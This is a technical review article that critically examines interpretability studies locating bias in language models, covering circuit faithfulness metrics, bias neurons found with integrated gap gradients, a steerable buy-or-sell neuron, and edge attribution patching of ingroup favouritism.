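Attention heads named after one task may also serve others. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared IOI with a task in which the model reads about several coloured objects and gives the colour of one of them. The two circuits shared most of their components. Wang and colleagues had also found that most of the name movers, including the backup and negative ones, affected predictions on repeated sequences of random tokens. A "name mover" is therefore probably a more general copying head, and disabling it to remove one bias could damage unrelated abilities.

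The procedure that Wang and colleagues describe should fail if both names occur twice, because it would drop both. They tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about "John" instead, it was 0.4%. So the model relies on repetition, but it still chose the right name in more than three quarters of the cases where the procedure gives no answer. A benchmark made only of ordinary IOI sentences would not have exposed this weakness, but Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

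*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined these prompts and found that the circuit run alone did better than the full model. This happened because researchers isolate the circuit by keeping the paths from the second "John" to the duplicate token heads and ablating those from all other words, including the second "Mary". The isolated circuit can't detect that "Mary" has occurred twice, so it drops only "John". Restoring ten edges from the second "Mary" brought the circuit closest to the full model, with a faithfulness of 0.77. The model used all the original components on the new prompts, but the original list of edges did not describe how it used them.

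Findings about other models depend on what researchers compare. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reached the conclusion in its title. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. A set qualified if swapping in its outputs from another prompt changed the answer to match that prompt more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their training seed, needed two each. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. With a 95% threshold, one model's count went from two to three and back during the second half of its training. These counts are much lower than 26 because He and colleagues looked for heads that are enough to transfer an answer, not the heads that compute it.

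*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares sets of directions in the activations instead of heads. Swapping such a set reversed the answer in three sizes of GPT-2 and in LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In five of the six models, removing the smallest such set at only one of two positions, the second "John" or the last token, left much of the ability intact. Removing it at both brought performance close to chance. Models may therefore represent the answer in the same way even if they use different heads to compute it. An auditor who finds the heads behind a bias in one model has to look for them again in the next, even if the two models differ only in their random seed.

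### A score that depends on the test

The 87% figure depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit and varied one choice at a time. The score fell when they replaced heads' outputs with those from a single altered prompt instead of an average over many. It also fell when they ablated the other components at every token position instead of only where the circuit specifies. It rose when they ablated edges instead of whole heads. The version closest to the claimed circuit, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did.

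The score also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. When Miller and colleagues calculated the score prompt by prompt, they found some values in the tens of thousands of percent. A good average can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit doesn't match the model.

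Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation helps define the task. Replacing outputs with their average over the reference prompts keeps only the information those prompts have in common. In the IOI test, this includes the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit does not need components to compute it. Replacing outputs with zero would delete this fact too, and the circuit would need more components. Averaging could also mislead a bias audit. If all the reference applications came from women, the average would still contain the applicant's gender, and the heads that detect gender would appear unnecessary.

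A faithfulness score also provides little information about a model's mistakes, which an auditor usually wants to explain. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the 26-head circuit gives the same name as the full model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

| Replacement for components outside the circuit | Faithfulness | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
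|---|---|---|---|
| Average over reference prompts | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Output from one altered prompt | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Learned constant | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% |

Only two answers were possible, so with averages the circuit gave the right name in about 85% of the cases where the model gave the wrong one. The setting with the lowest faithfulness reproduced the most errors. Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads and added 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Most of these errors therefore depended on heads at positions that the original explanation had left out.

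## Neurons credited with stereotypes and investment advice

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so Wang and colleagues could test them one at a time. Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, has about 458,000 neurons, and researchers looking for the few behind a stereotype often use gradients to narrow the search. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when a number inside the model changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives this rate for every neuron.

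### From a slope to a share of the bias

A slope at a single point can mislead. If a model already gives "he" a probability of 99%, a slightly stronger push towards "he" changes almost nothing, so even the neurons behind the prediction have gradients near zero. Integrated gradients, a general method from 2017, averages the slope along a path instead. The researcher picks a baseline x′, moves in steps from x′ to the actual input x, and credits feature i with

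IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output being explained, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input, and the integral is the average slope of F along that path.

A stereotype is a difference between two predictions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, therefore replaced F with the gap between the probabilities of two demographic groups, d₁ and d₂. They move one neuron's output w from 0 to the value w̄ that it had on the prompt, and call the result integrated gap gradients:

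IG²(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ ∂|P(d₁ | αw̄) − P(d₂ | αw̄)| / ∂w dα

The score approximates the integral with 20 steps. Because only one neuron's value changes, the exact integral equals the gap with the neuron at its normal value minus the gap with the neuron at 0. The score therefore estimates the effect of zero ablation and shares its weakness that zero is an arbitrary value for a component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes.

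An invented example shows why the gap matters. After "The gender of this lonely person is", a model gives "female" a probability of 50% and "male" 30%. Setting neuron A to zero changes these to 42% and 38%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 4, so A scores 0.16. Neuron B signals that the answer should be a gender. Setting it to zero lowers both probabilities by 20 points, which leaves the gap unchanged, so B scores 0. Ordinary integrated gradients, applied to the word "female", would give B a score of 0.20 and A only 0.08.

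Liu and colleagues tested the method on BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in missing words, and on FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on anti-stereotypical data. Their 193,800 prompts combine 17 templates, 600 adjectives and 19 pairs of groups, such as poor and rich. They call a neuron a social bias neuron if its score is at least a fifth of the highest, and suppress it by setting its output to 0. In FairBERTa, suppressing the neurons found for gender with negative adjectives reduced the gap by 23%, and doubling their outputs increased it by 29%. Suppressing or doubling the outputs of the same number of random neurons changed the gap very little. The selected neurons contribute to the bias, but suppressing them left more than three quarters of the gap.

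The effect also appeared on StereoSet, a benchmark that compares stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and nonsensical sentences. Suppression lowered RoBERTa's preference for the stereotype from 62.5% to 57.4%, where 50% would mean no preference. RoBERTa still preferred meaningful sentences to nonsense 91.4% of the time, down from 91.7%. Suppressing every neuron that ordinary integrated gradients linked to either group lowered the stereotype score further, to 53.8%, but it also reduced the preference for meaningful sentences to 30.6%. Neurons like B in the example would explain that drop.

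These neurons are specific to narrow combinations of group and judgement. For ethnicity, the method found an average of 14.6 neurons in BERT. About 11 of them recurred when only the template changed, but almost none (0.3 on average) recurred when the pair of groups or the type of adjective changed. Finding the neurons for one stereotype therefore does little to help locate those for another.

Liu and colleagues also argue that retraining moves bias neurons instead of removing them. FairBERTa had about as many as RoBERTa (10.1 and 10.4 on average), but 26% of them were in the first two of its 12 layers, compared with 2.9% in RoBERTa. The count can't support this claim because the cut-off for counting a neuron is relative to the highest score. If retraining had made every neuron's contribution ten times smaller, the count would have stayed the same.

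In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) see two obstacles to using the method on larger models. A single neuron in a low layer has little effect on the output, and fixed pairs such as driver and doctor leave out other comparisons, such as driver and waiter. They replace the gap with the inverse of the entropy over all groups, so a unit scores higher if it makes the model more certain of any one group. They score only the inputs to the unembedding matrix, which are coordinates of the final residual stream rather than MLP neurons.

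### Bias neurons in four languages

Gamboa and colleagues applied integrated gap gradients to the MLP neurons of three current chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 with 7 billion. They covered English, Chinese, German and Filipino, and seven kinds of bias, including age, religion and disability. To find the neurons, they turned each sentence pair in translations of CrowS-Pairs into a fill-in-the-blank question. They kept the sign of the gap between the two answers, so a neuron scores highly only if it pushes the model towards the stereotypical one. Then they set the 500 highest-scoring neurons, roughly 0.1% of the total, to zero.

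They measured the result on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about two people. In one example, a straight man and a gay man are at the doctor's, and the question is which of them has AIDS. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is

s = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotypical answers − 1)

where the share counts only answers that name one of the two people. The table also gives accuracy on general exam questions in the four languages.

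| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Exam accuracy before | Exam accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Llama's bias fell by 85%, but the model also lost the most ability, and the two may be connected. A model that picked among the three answers at random would be right a third of the time and name each person equally often, so its bias score would be 0. Llama's exam results show that it was not guessing at random after the edit, but part of the drop in bias could still come from the lost ability.

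The bias score is also limited because it is a weighted average over only the 150 stereotypes on which the unmodified model was most biased. Almost any change to the model tends to reduce the most extreme scores, and the average leaves out stereotypes that were weak before the edit but strong after it.

Gamboa and colleagues also tested a second method, which selects neurons that are active on one kind of biased text and on little else, so it relies on correlation alone. It selected more neurons for each kind of bias than the gradient-based method did (between 747 and 1,691 on average), yet silencing them lowered the bias score by only 20% in Llama, 5% in Olmo and 1% in Gemma. The gradient-based method therefore found neurons with more influence on these answers. The paper doesn't report how silencing the second method's neurons affected exam accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the difference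 is specific to bias.

Most of the neurons credited with stereotypes in Llama are in its last two layers, 31 and 32. Those for disability are an exception, with clusters in layers 1–2, 7–8 and 11. In Olmo, the distribution across layers hardly changed over eight published snapshots from the later stages of training. Gamboa and colleagues take this as a sign that the model acquired the pattern before its developers trained it to follow instructions, although a stable distribution doesn't show that the neurons kept the same function.

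When Gamboa and colleagues searched each language separately, any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of their 500 neurons. English and Chinese generally overlapped most, and pairs that included Filipino overlapped least. The researchers call the sets largely distinct, but two random sets of 500 neurons would share only about 0.1%, so even the lowest figure is far above chance. The low overlap for Filipino may also reflect its prompts, which covered only gender and sexual orientation. The study doesn't settle whether neurons found in one language affect the model's behavior in another, because the researchers did not silence the neurons found with English prompts and then test the model in Filipino.

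### Gender neurons and general neurons

*Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) offers an explanation of why such edits damage other abilities. Yu and Ananiadou considered gradient methods too slow for models of this size, although Gamboa and colleagues later needed only 9 to 13 hours of GPU time per run. Yu and Ananiadou instead measured how much a neuron's contribution to the residual stream raises the log probability of the predicted word. They then searched for earlier neurons that feed the high-scoring ones. They also count single dimensions inside attention heads as neurons.

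They found two kinds of neuron in Llama-7B, an early Meta model, using the prompts "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a". "Gender neurons" respond to the profession. One of them, in an attention head in layer 18, makes words like "himself" more likely when its value is positive and words like "herself" more likely when it is negative. Its value was 0.38 for the guard and −0.41 for the nurse.

"General neurons" respond to the marker that opens every text. A token can receive information only from earlier tokens, so these neurons compute the same thing there for every prompt, whether it mentions a nurse or a guard. They still ranked among the ten most important neurons on average across 1,000 prompts about gender. When Yu and Ananiadou disabled two of them in layer 2, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 31.5% on reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% on arithmetic. The model then completed "3+5="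 with 1. A neuron in layer 19 that normally promotes "eight" had dropped from 3.79 to 0.48, because its input depends on the output of earlier layers. An automatic search for bias can therefore select neurons that the model needs for unrelated tasks such as arithmetic, and adding more prompts about gender doesn't filter them out.

Their editing method collects 150 candidates, discards those that act mainly at the opening marker, and disables each of the rest in turn to see how bias and arithmetic change. It then switches off the 50 that do best on this test. The next table compares the method with other edits of Llama-7B. Higher StereoSet scores, which combine fairness with a preference for meaningful sentences, are better, as are smaller WinoGender gaps.

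| Edit | StereoSet | WinoGender gap | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| Three-step selection | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| 50 neurons with the largest values | 62.8 | 1.16 | 31.5% | 7.2% |
| 50 neurons by importance score alone | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |
| Retraining on reversed stereotypes | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5% | 54.2% |

The three-step selection preserved ability but reduced bias less than retraining did. The arithmetic score stayed stable partly because the method excludes neurons that matter for arithmetic from the selection, so the reading score is better evidence that ability was preserved. In Llama2-7B, the same method reduced the WinoGender gap but left the StereoSet score unchanged at 58.9.

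Results for Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on Llama, confirm that a broken model can score well on a bias test. Disabling the 50 neurons with the largest values cut the WinoGender gap from 1.16 to 0.13, the smallest gap from any edit to that model. It also reduced accuracy on a test with two possible answers to 50.2%, about the same as guessing.

### One neuron for buying or selling

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, studied investment advice, where the bias concerns a decision instead of a social group. They used a test from earlier work by several of the same researchers. The model receives equal amounts of matched good and bad news about one of 427 stocks and must answer "buy" or "sell". The score is

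π = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells)

so 1 means that the model always buys, −1 that it always sells, and 0 that it does each equally often.

To find a neuron that controls this score, they computed how steeply the difference between the logits of "buy" and "sell" changes with each neuron, averaged over stocks. For the neurons with the steepest slopes, they added a constant Δ to the neuron's output at every token and recorded π as they varied Δ. They worked out the values of Δ for a range of target scores on one group of stocks, checked them on another, and kept the neuron with the smallest error.

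| Model | π, unmodified | Δ for neutrality | π at that setting | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.575 | −11.44 | −0.010 | 29.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.623 | −4.43 | −0.026 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.095 | 3.55 | 0.010 | 21.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.000 | 0 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Mistral-24B | −0.029 | 0 | −0.029 | 0% |

A score of 0.575 means that Qwen3 chose "buy" about 79% of the time. In four of the models, adjusting the neuron could move the score across nearly the whole range from −1 to 1. At the neutral setting, Qwen3's answers still changed with the balance of good and bad evidence in the news about as steeply as before, but it now switched from selling to buying when that evidence was evenly balanced.

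The last column shows that the dial moved decisions in one direction less consistently in some models than in others. For Qwen3 and Llama 4, nearly all the changed decisions went from "buy" to "sell". DeepSeek's score corresponds to a net shift of only about 4% of decisions, yet 21% changed, so roughly 13% must have gone from "buy" to "sell" and 8% the other way.

The stated reasons changed along with the decisions. Given the same news about Boeing, Qwen3 recommended buying because of a defence contract and better production efficiency, but at the neutral setting it recommended selling because of weak cash flow and delays. Neither explanation reveals the model's general bias towards buying.

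Park and colleagues also let Qwen3 do its own research on earnings calls. Shifting the model to neutral increased the share of its searches aimed at finding bad news by 88% relative to the unmodified model. This required a Δ of −34.42, three times the value from the simpler test, so the neutral setting depends on the task. Changing Δ also changed which stocks the model picked for a simulated portfolio of the 100 highest-ranked stocks. At the strongest settings, the portfolio's risk-adjusted returns beat those of 95% of 500 random portfolios. The simulation covers only 28 weeks and ignores trading costs, and the researchers don't present it as a profitable strategy.

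Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the tilt. Park and colleagues ran seven of them, including two on finance, on each model in three settings: leaning towards selling, neutral and leaning towards buying. No score fell by more than 1.6 percentage points, and no drop was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Models with opposite leanings can therefore score almost the same on a test of financial knowledge. The balanced-news test does reveal the difference, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

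### Whether the dial is the cause

It is tempting to conclude that the selected neuron is the source of Qwen3's preference for buying. The experiment doesn't show this. An MLP block adds the sum of aᵢvᵢ over all its neurons to the residual stream, where aᵢ is a neuron's output and vᵢ its output vector. Adding Δ to the output of neuron n gives

sum of aᵢvᵢ + Δvₙ

The extra term doesn't contain aₙ, so the dial is ordinary steering along the direction vₙ. It would work just as well if the neuron never activated on prompts about stocks.

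The search also doesn't measure what a neuron contributes when nobody pushes it. Integrated gap gradients multiply the average slope by the neuron's actual value, so a silent neuron scores 0. Park and colleagues pick candidates using the slope without that factor, then rank them by how accurately a push produces the target scores. Suppose neuron X has a slope of 0.1 and a normal output of 5, while neuron Y has a slope of 0.5 and a normal output of 0. If the slopes are constant, X adds 0.5 to the preference for buying and Y adds nothing, but Y is more likely to become a candidate.

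The results also support this. Gemma and Mistral show no bias, yet each has a neuron that can shift its advice. With Δ at −5, Gemma changed its advice on Pfizer from "buy" to "sell". In Qwen3, at least five neurons in three different layers met the criteria, and four of them could shift the advice across its full range. One would expect this if many directions in the residual stream lead to the same decision.

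The study's controls address other questions. Testing on held-out stocks shows that the settings are not tailored to particular companies, and the benchmarks show that steering the neuron leaves most abilities intact. Two standard steering methods, which change thousands of numbers per token, gave similar control, so the single neuron is a compact way to steer. Park and colleagues do not report ablating the neuron, pushing random neurons equally hard, or measuring the values the neuron normally takes. Pushing random neurons would be especially useful for DeepSeek, because it would show how many decisions change under any disturbance of that size.

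Steering can suggest that a neuron is sufficient, while ablation can suggest that it is necessary (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected 53 to 92 of BERT's 9,216 neurons for detecting machine-written text. The selection passed a test of sufficiency. But for five of the six text generators studied, replacing these neurons with their averages lowered a classifier's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points, about the same as for random neurons, because thousands of others carried the same information.

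Changing a neuron's activation by a large amount can also produce the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention move activations outside their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others can activate pathways that ordinary inputs leave dormant. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested this by planting such pathways in models, so that the researchers knew which successes depended on them. On a task about gender, measuring how far an activation had moved from natural ones identified these false successes less accurately than guessing. Interventions optimised to produce a result also tended to use the hidden pathways. Choosing the neuron that best controls the output from hundreds of thousands is also a form of optimisation,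 so the investment neurons could have worked through such pathways too.

Other work shows how to reduce this risk. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) sets neurons only to the 1st or 99th percentile of the values they take on real inputs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which studies how models state their certainty, repeats each intervention at the next token as a control. In one test, the intervention and the control disturbed the activations about equally, but the intervention restored 24.3% of the effect and the control restored none.

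The most direct test for Qwen3 would be to replace the neuron's output with zero, or with its average over texts unrelated to investing, and measure π again. An average over the stock prompts would preserve any constant push towards buying. If π dropped from 0.575 to near 0, that would normally mean the neuron was responsible for most of the tilt. If π stayed the same, the neuron would probably be just a convenient place to steer the model rather than a cause of the tilt, although other neurons might have compensated for its loss.

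## A circuit that favours "us" over "them"

A neuron or head may serve several computations at once, so some researchers look for bias in the edges between components instead. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Localized, unstable, and entangled* to study the tendency to describe "us" (the ingroup) more warmly than "them" (the outgroup), a bias that can involve any social group. They studied GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B.

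Earlier work had found this bias in models' outputs. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, compared models with human-written web text and found similar levels of bias in most base models, which are trained only to predict text. Models further trained to follow instructions showed less bias. According to Gates Cambridge's summary, *Are AI models as divided as we are?*, the team tested more than 70 models. All four models that Prama and colleagues studied are base models, so their results may not apply to chatbots.

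### What the prompts and the score measure

The 660 prompts combine 165 identities, such as liberals, nurses and Yankees fans, with four sentence patterns. A typical prompt is "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and the model predicts the next word. Prama and colleagues also made two altered versions of each prompt, one replacing the identity with "abc" and the other replacing "we" with "they".

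Their bias score uses a list that gives 10,219 English words a happiness rating from 1 to 9. Words above 6 count as positive and words below 4 as negative. For each prompt, the researchers take the model's most probable next words and add up the probabilities of the positive ones (P₊) and the negative ones (P₋):

L₁ = average over prompts of (P₊ − P₋)

If the positive words had a combined probability of 30% and the negative ones 5%, the prompt would score 0.25. A second score, L₂, counts only P₊.

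A model that favours "us" should score higher on "we" prompts than on "they" prompts. But the published L₁ scores are higher for "they" in all four models (in Llama-2, 0.246 compared with 0.175 for "we"), and the L₂ scores are higher for "they" in three. The researchers might have reversed the sign for outgroup prompts, but elsewhere in the paper they read a lower outgroup score as more negative, which suggests they didn't.

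The evidence for the bias comes from longer texts. The researchers had each model continue 75 matched pairs of prompts for 30 tokens and scored the whole continuation. The "we" texts averaged 0.22 to 0.23 and the "they" texts 0.12 to 0.17. The difference was statistically significant in every model, although scores within each group varied by more than the gap between the averages. Anyone who can run the models can make this comparison without examining their internals. The benchmarks CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet would be a poor substitute, because they rank GPT-2 Small as the least biased of the four models even though it has the highest ingroup score.

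The choice of altered prompt matters even more, because it determines what patching can find. Replacing "we" with "they" isolates the effect of the pronoun, while replacing "liberals" with "abc" isolates the effect of the named group. Prama and colleagues used the "abc" version for their main analyses, because small circuits usually came closer to the full model's score with it, and ran it separately on "we" prompts and "they" prompts. The resulting circuits therefore show how naming a group changes the tone of the next word under each pronoun, which is related to favouring "us" over "them" but not the same.

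### Estimating thousands of edges at once

Activation patching gives the exact effect of an edge E on the score L, where e_altered is the activation that E carries on the altered prompt:

effect of E = | L(clean prompt, E set to e_altered) − L(clean prompt) |

Every edge needs its own run. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges between its components, so 660 prompts would require more than 21 million runs. Attribution patching avoids this by using gradients. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it as a linear approximation to activation patching, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges:

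effect of E ≈ | (e_altered − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e |

The method, called edge attribution patching (EAP), runs the model once on each prompt to get both activations for every edge, and uses one backward pass to get every gradient. It needs only these three passes per pair of prompts, however many edges the model has.

EAP measures the slope at the clean prompt and assumes it stays constant all the way to the altered prompt. Suppose an edge carries the value 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one, and the slope at 2 is 0.10. EAP estimates an effect of 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. If the slope averages only 0.06 between 2 and 0, the true effect is 0.12. EAP can also miss an important edge if the slope at the clean prompt is near zero. Integrated gradients address this problem. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two classes of failure in which attribution patching overlooks important components.

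Syed and colleagues compared EAP with exact patching on a small model that completes documentation for computer code. The two sets of scores matched poorly (R² = 0.27), and EAP made effects look about twice as large as they were. Its rankings were still useful. Across three tasks, EAP was better overall at recovering circuits that researchers had worked out by hand than ACDC, the slower automated method that Chintam and colleagues used on GPT-2. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first, then a slower method on the edges that remain.

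Prama and colleagues use a variant:

score(source → destination) = | ∇L at the destination · (source's clean activation − source's altered activation) |

When the destination is an attention head, the researchers take the gradient at the head's value vector, which has 64 entries in GPT-2 Small. The source's activation has 768. A dot product requires two vectors of the same length, and they don't explain how they matched the lengths, so it is unclear what the scores for these edges measure.

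### How much of the bias thirty edges explain

Prama and colleagues conclude that a small number of edges recover "a substantial portion" of the bias signal. To test this, they kept the 30 highest-scoring edges, ablated all the others and measured how far the score moved from the full model's. The percentages in brackets are that gap divided by the full model's score.

| Model | Ingroup score | Gap for the 30-edge circuit | Outgroup score | Gap for the 30-edge circuit |
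|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 | 0.168 (61%) | 0.293 | 0.203 (69%) |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 | 0.214 (86%) | 0.289 | 0.220 (76%) |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 | 0.142 (81%) | 0.246 | 0.209 (85%) |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 | 0.150 (64%) | 0.267 | 0.190 (71%) |

Every circuit misses well over half of the score. The paper ranks the models by the raw gap, which makes Llama-2's ingroup circuit look the most faithful. But Llama-2 also has the lowest ingroup score, and relative to that score its circuit is the second worst. Recovering 39% of GPT-2 Small's score with 30 of its 32,491 edges would still be impressive, but the study doesn't compare those edges with 30 random ones. It also doesn't report the score on the "abc" prompts. If the ablation inserts activations from those prompts, a circuit with no edges would already have that score.

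The paper's other evidence for localisation is that the total EAP score drops by at least 90% in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3 after the top 5% of edges are removed. But the researchers used the same score to rank the edges. Suppose five edges out of 100 score 18 each and the other 95 share a total of 10. Removing the top five lowers the total by 90%, whatever happens to the model's output. When Prama and colleagues patched the top 5% of edges and measured the bias itself, the bias fell by 5.7% in GPT-2 Small, 15.0% in GPT-2 Large, 27.1% in Llama-2 and 35.5% in Llama-3.

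Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, had already applied EAP to GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. Their prompts covered 224 nationalities, as in "Afghan people are so", and, for gender bias, 320 professions, as in "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded". For the main experiments they replaced the nationality with "Emirati" and the profession with "broadcaster", words for which the models showed little bias. Their removal curve does track a bias score, and it falls much more slowly. Lowering the score by 90% required removing the top 40% of edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2 and the top 60% in GPT-2 Large. Chandna and colleagues take this as evidence that a few edges encode the bias, but removing 40% of a model's edges would probably disrupt almost anything it does.

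The two studies also place the edges in different layers, counted here from 0.

| Model | Layers | Us-versus-them edges | Nationality and gender edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | most at 8–9 | 2–6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | most near 25 | mainly 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 |
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | mostly 16–23 | 0–11 and 30–31 |

Different biases may use different layers. The studies also scored the outputs and altered the prompts differently, so the comparison can't show which of these differences caused the disagreement.

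### Shared edges and sampling noise

Prama and colleagues compared the top 300 edges for "we" prompts with the top 300 for "they" prompts. The two sets shared 76% of their edges in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 and 33% in Llama-3. Two random sets of 300 would share about 0.9% in GPT-2 Small and 0.05% or less in the other models. The researchers conclude that the ingroup and outgroup circuits overlap but are more distinct in the larger models.

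Both sets come from the same model and nearly identical prompts, so they should overlap more than chance. A more useful comparison is how much two runs of the same analysis differ. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG, a version of EAP that uses integrated gradients. They resampled the prompts 100 times and looked for the circuit each time, using three standard tasks and three models. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined, which for circuits of equal size means that each shared about 72% of its edges with the other.

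By this standard, the ingroup and outgroup circuits in GPT-2 Small differ no more than circuits from two runs on the same task might. The overlaps in the Llama models are lower, but Méloux and colleagues also found that circuits varied more in Llama models than in GPT-2 Small. Prama and colleagues report no resampling, so part of the apparent difference between "us" and "them" circuits may be noise.

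The trend with size has another problem. Prama and colleagues count 542,257 edges in Llama-2, while Chandna and colleagues count 1,592,881, although their counts match for both versions of GPT-2. The likely reason is that Chandna and colleagues treat a head's query, key and value as three separate destinations, while Prama and colleagues did so only for GPT-2. If so, the top 300 edges are defined differently in GPT-2 and the Llama models, and the overlaps aren't directly comparable.

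Rewording a prompt can change most of its circuit. Chandna and colleagues found minimal overlap between the edges for "Afghan people are so" and those for "As expected, Afghan people are so". Their two gender templates shared many more edges, even though one describes a mistake and the other a miracle. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found the same sensitivity in grammatical tasks. In GPT-2 Small, the prompts for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups of templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues argue that averaging over templates, as Prama and colleagues do with their four patterns, can't produce one circuit for a task. But Méloux and colleagues found that circuits shared about 89% of their edges after paraphrasing, so the effect may depend on which templates researchers compare.

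### What fine-tuning does to the circuit

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. Prama and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the complete works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the prompts, and compared its top 300 edges before and after. GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its ingroup edges and 88% of its outgroup edges. GPT-2 Large kept only 10% of its outgroup edges, and Llama-2 kept only 2% of its ingroup edges. Llama-3 kept about half of each.

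They also applied ION, a debiasing method from Prama and colleagues' earlier *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (2025). It combines fine-tuning with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. In GPT-2 Small, 98% of the edges stayed the same. In Llama-3, none of the original ingroup edges remained in the top 300, yet the circuit computed from ingroup and outgroup prompts together kept 84% of its edges. This may be because the outgroup prompts dominate the combined ranking.

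Chandna and colleagues also saw the edges change in all three of their models, whether they trained them on Shakespeare or on texts that linked every country with positive words. They state that training on Shakespeare left the bias unchanged. Either the model began to produce the same bias through other edges, or EAP picked different edges from among many with similar scores. Repeating the analysis on resampled prompts before and after fine-tuning would help show which happened. An overlap of 2% is far below what Méloux and colleagues found from resampling alone, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the largest shifts.

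A list of edges is therefore a poor way for an auditor to check whether a bias is still there. The list can change while the bias stays the same, as with Shakespeare, or stay the same after training meant to reduce the bias, as in GPT-2 Small after ION. A developer who blocks certain edges in a base model would have to find them again and measure the outputs after every round of fine-tuning.

### The cost of removing the edges

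To test whether the edges cause the bias, Prama and colleagues replaced the activations on the top 1% with those from the altered prompts. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of edges drawn at random from the highly active ones. They then tested how well the models could judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA), choose the most sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and predict Wikipedia articles.

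| Model | Edges patched | Bias score | CoLA | HellaSwag | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | top 1% | −3.24% | −9.26% | −7.00% | 440 |
| | random | −1.62% | −12.96% | −5.45% | 1,576,099 |
| GPT-2 Large | top 1% | −14.76% | −12.28% | −23.68% | 2,020 |
| | random | −5.69% | −15.79% | −28.95% | 1,536,265 |
| Llama-2 7B | top 1% | −26.41% | −18.18% | −64.23% | 6,256 |
| | random | −6.27% | −16.36% | −65.57% | 8,023 |
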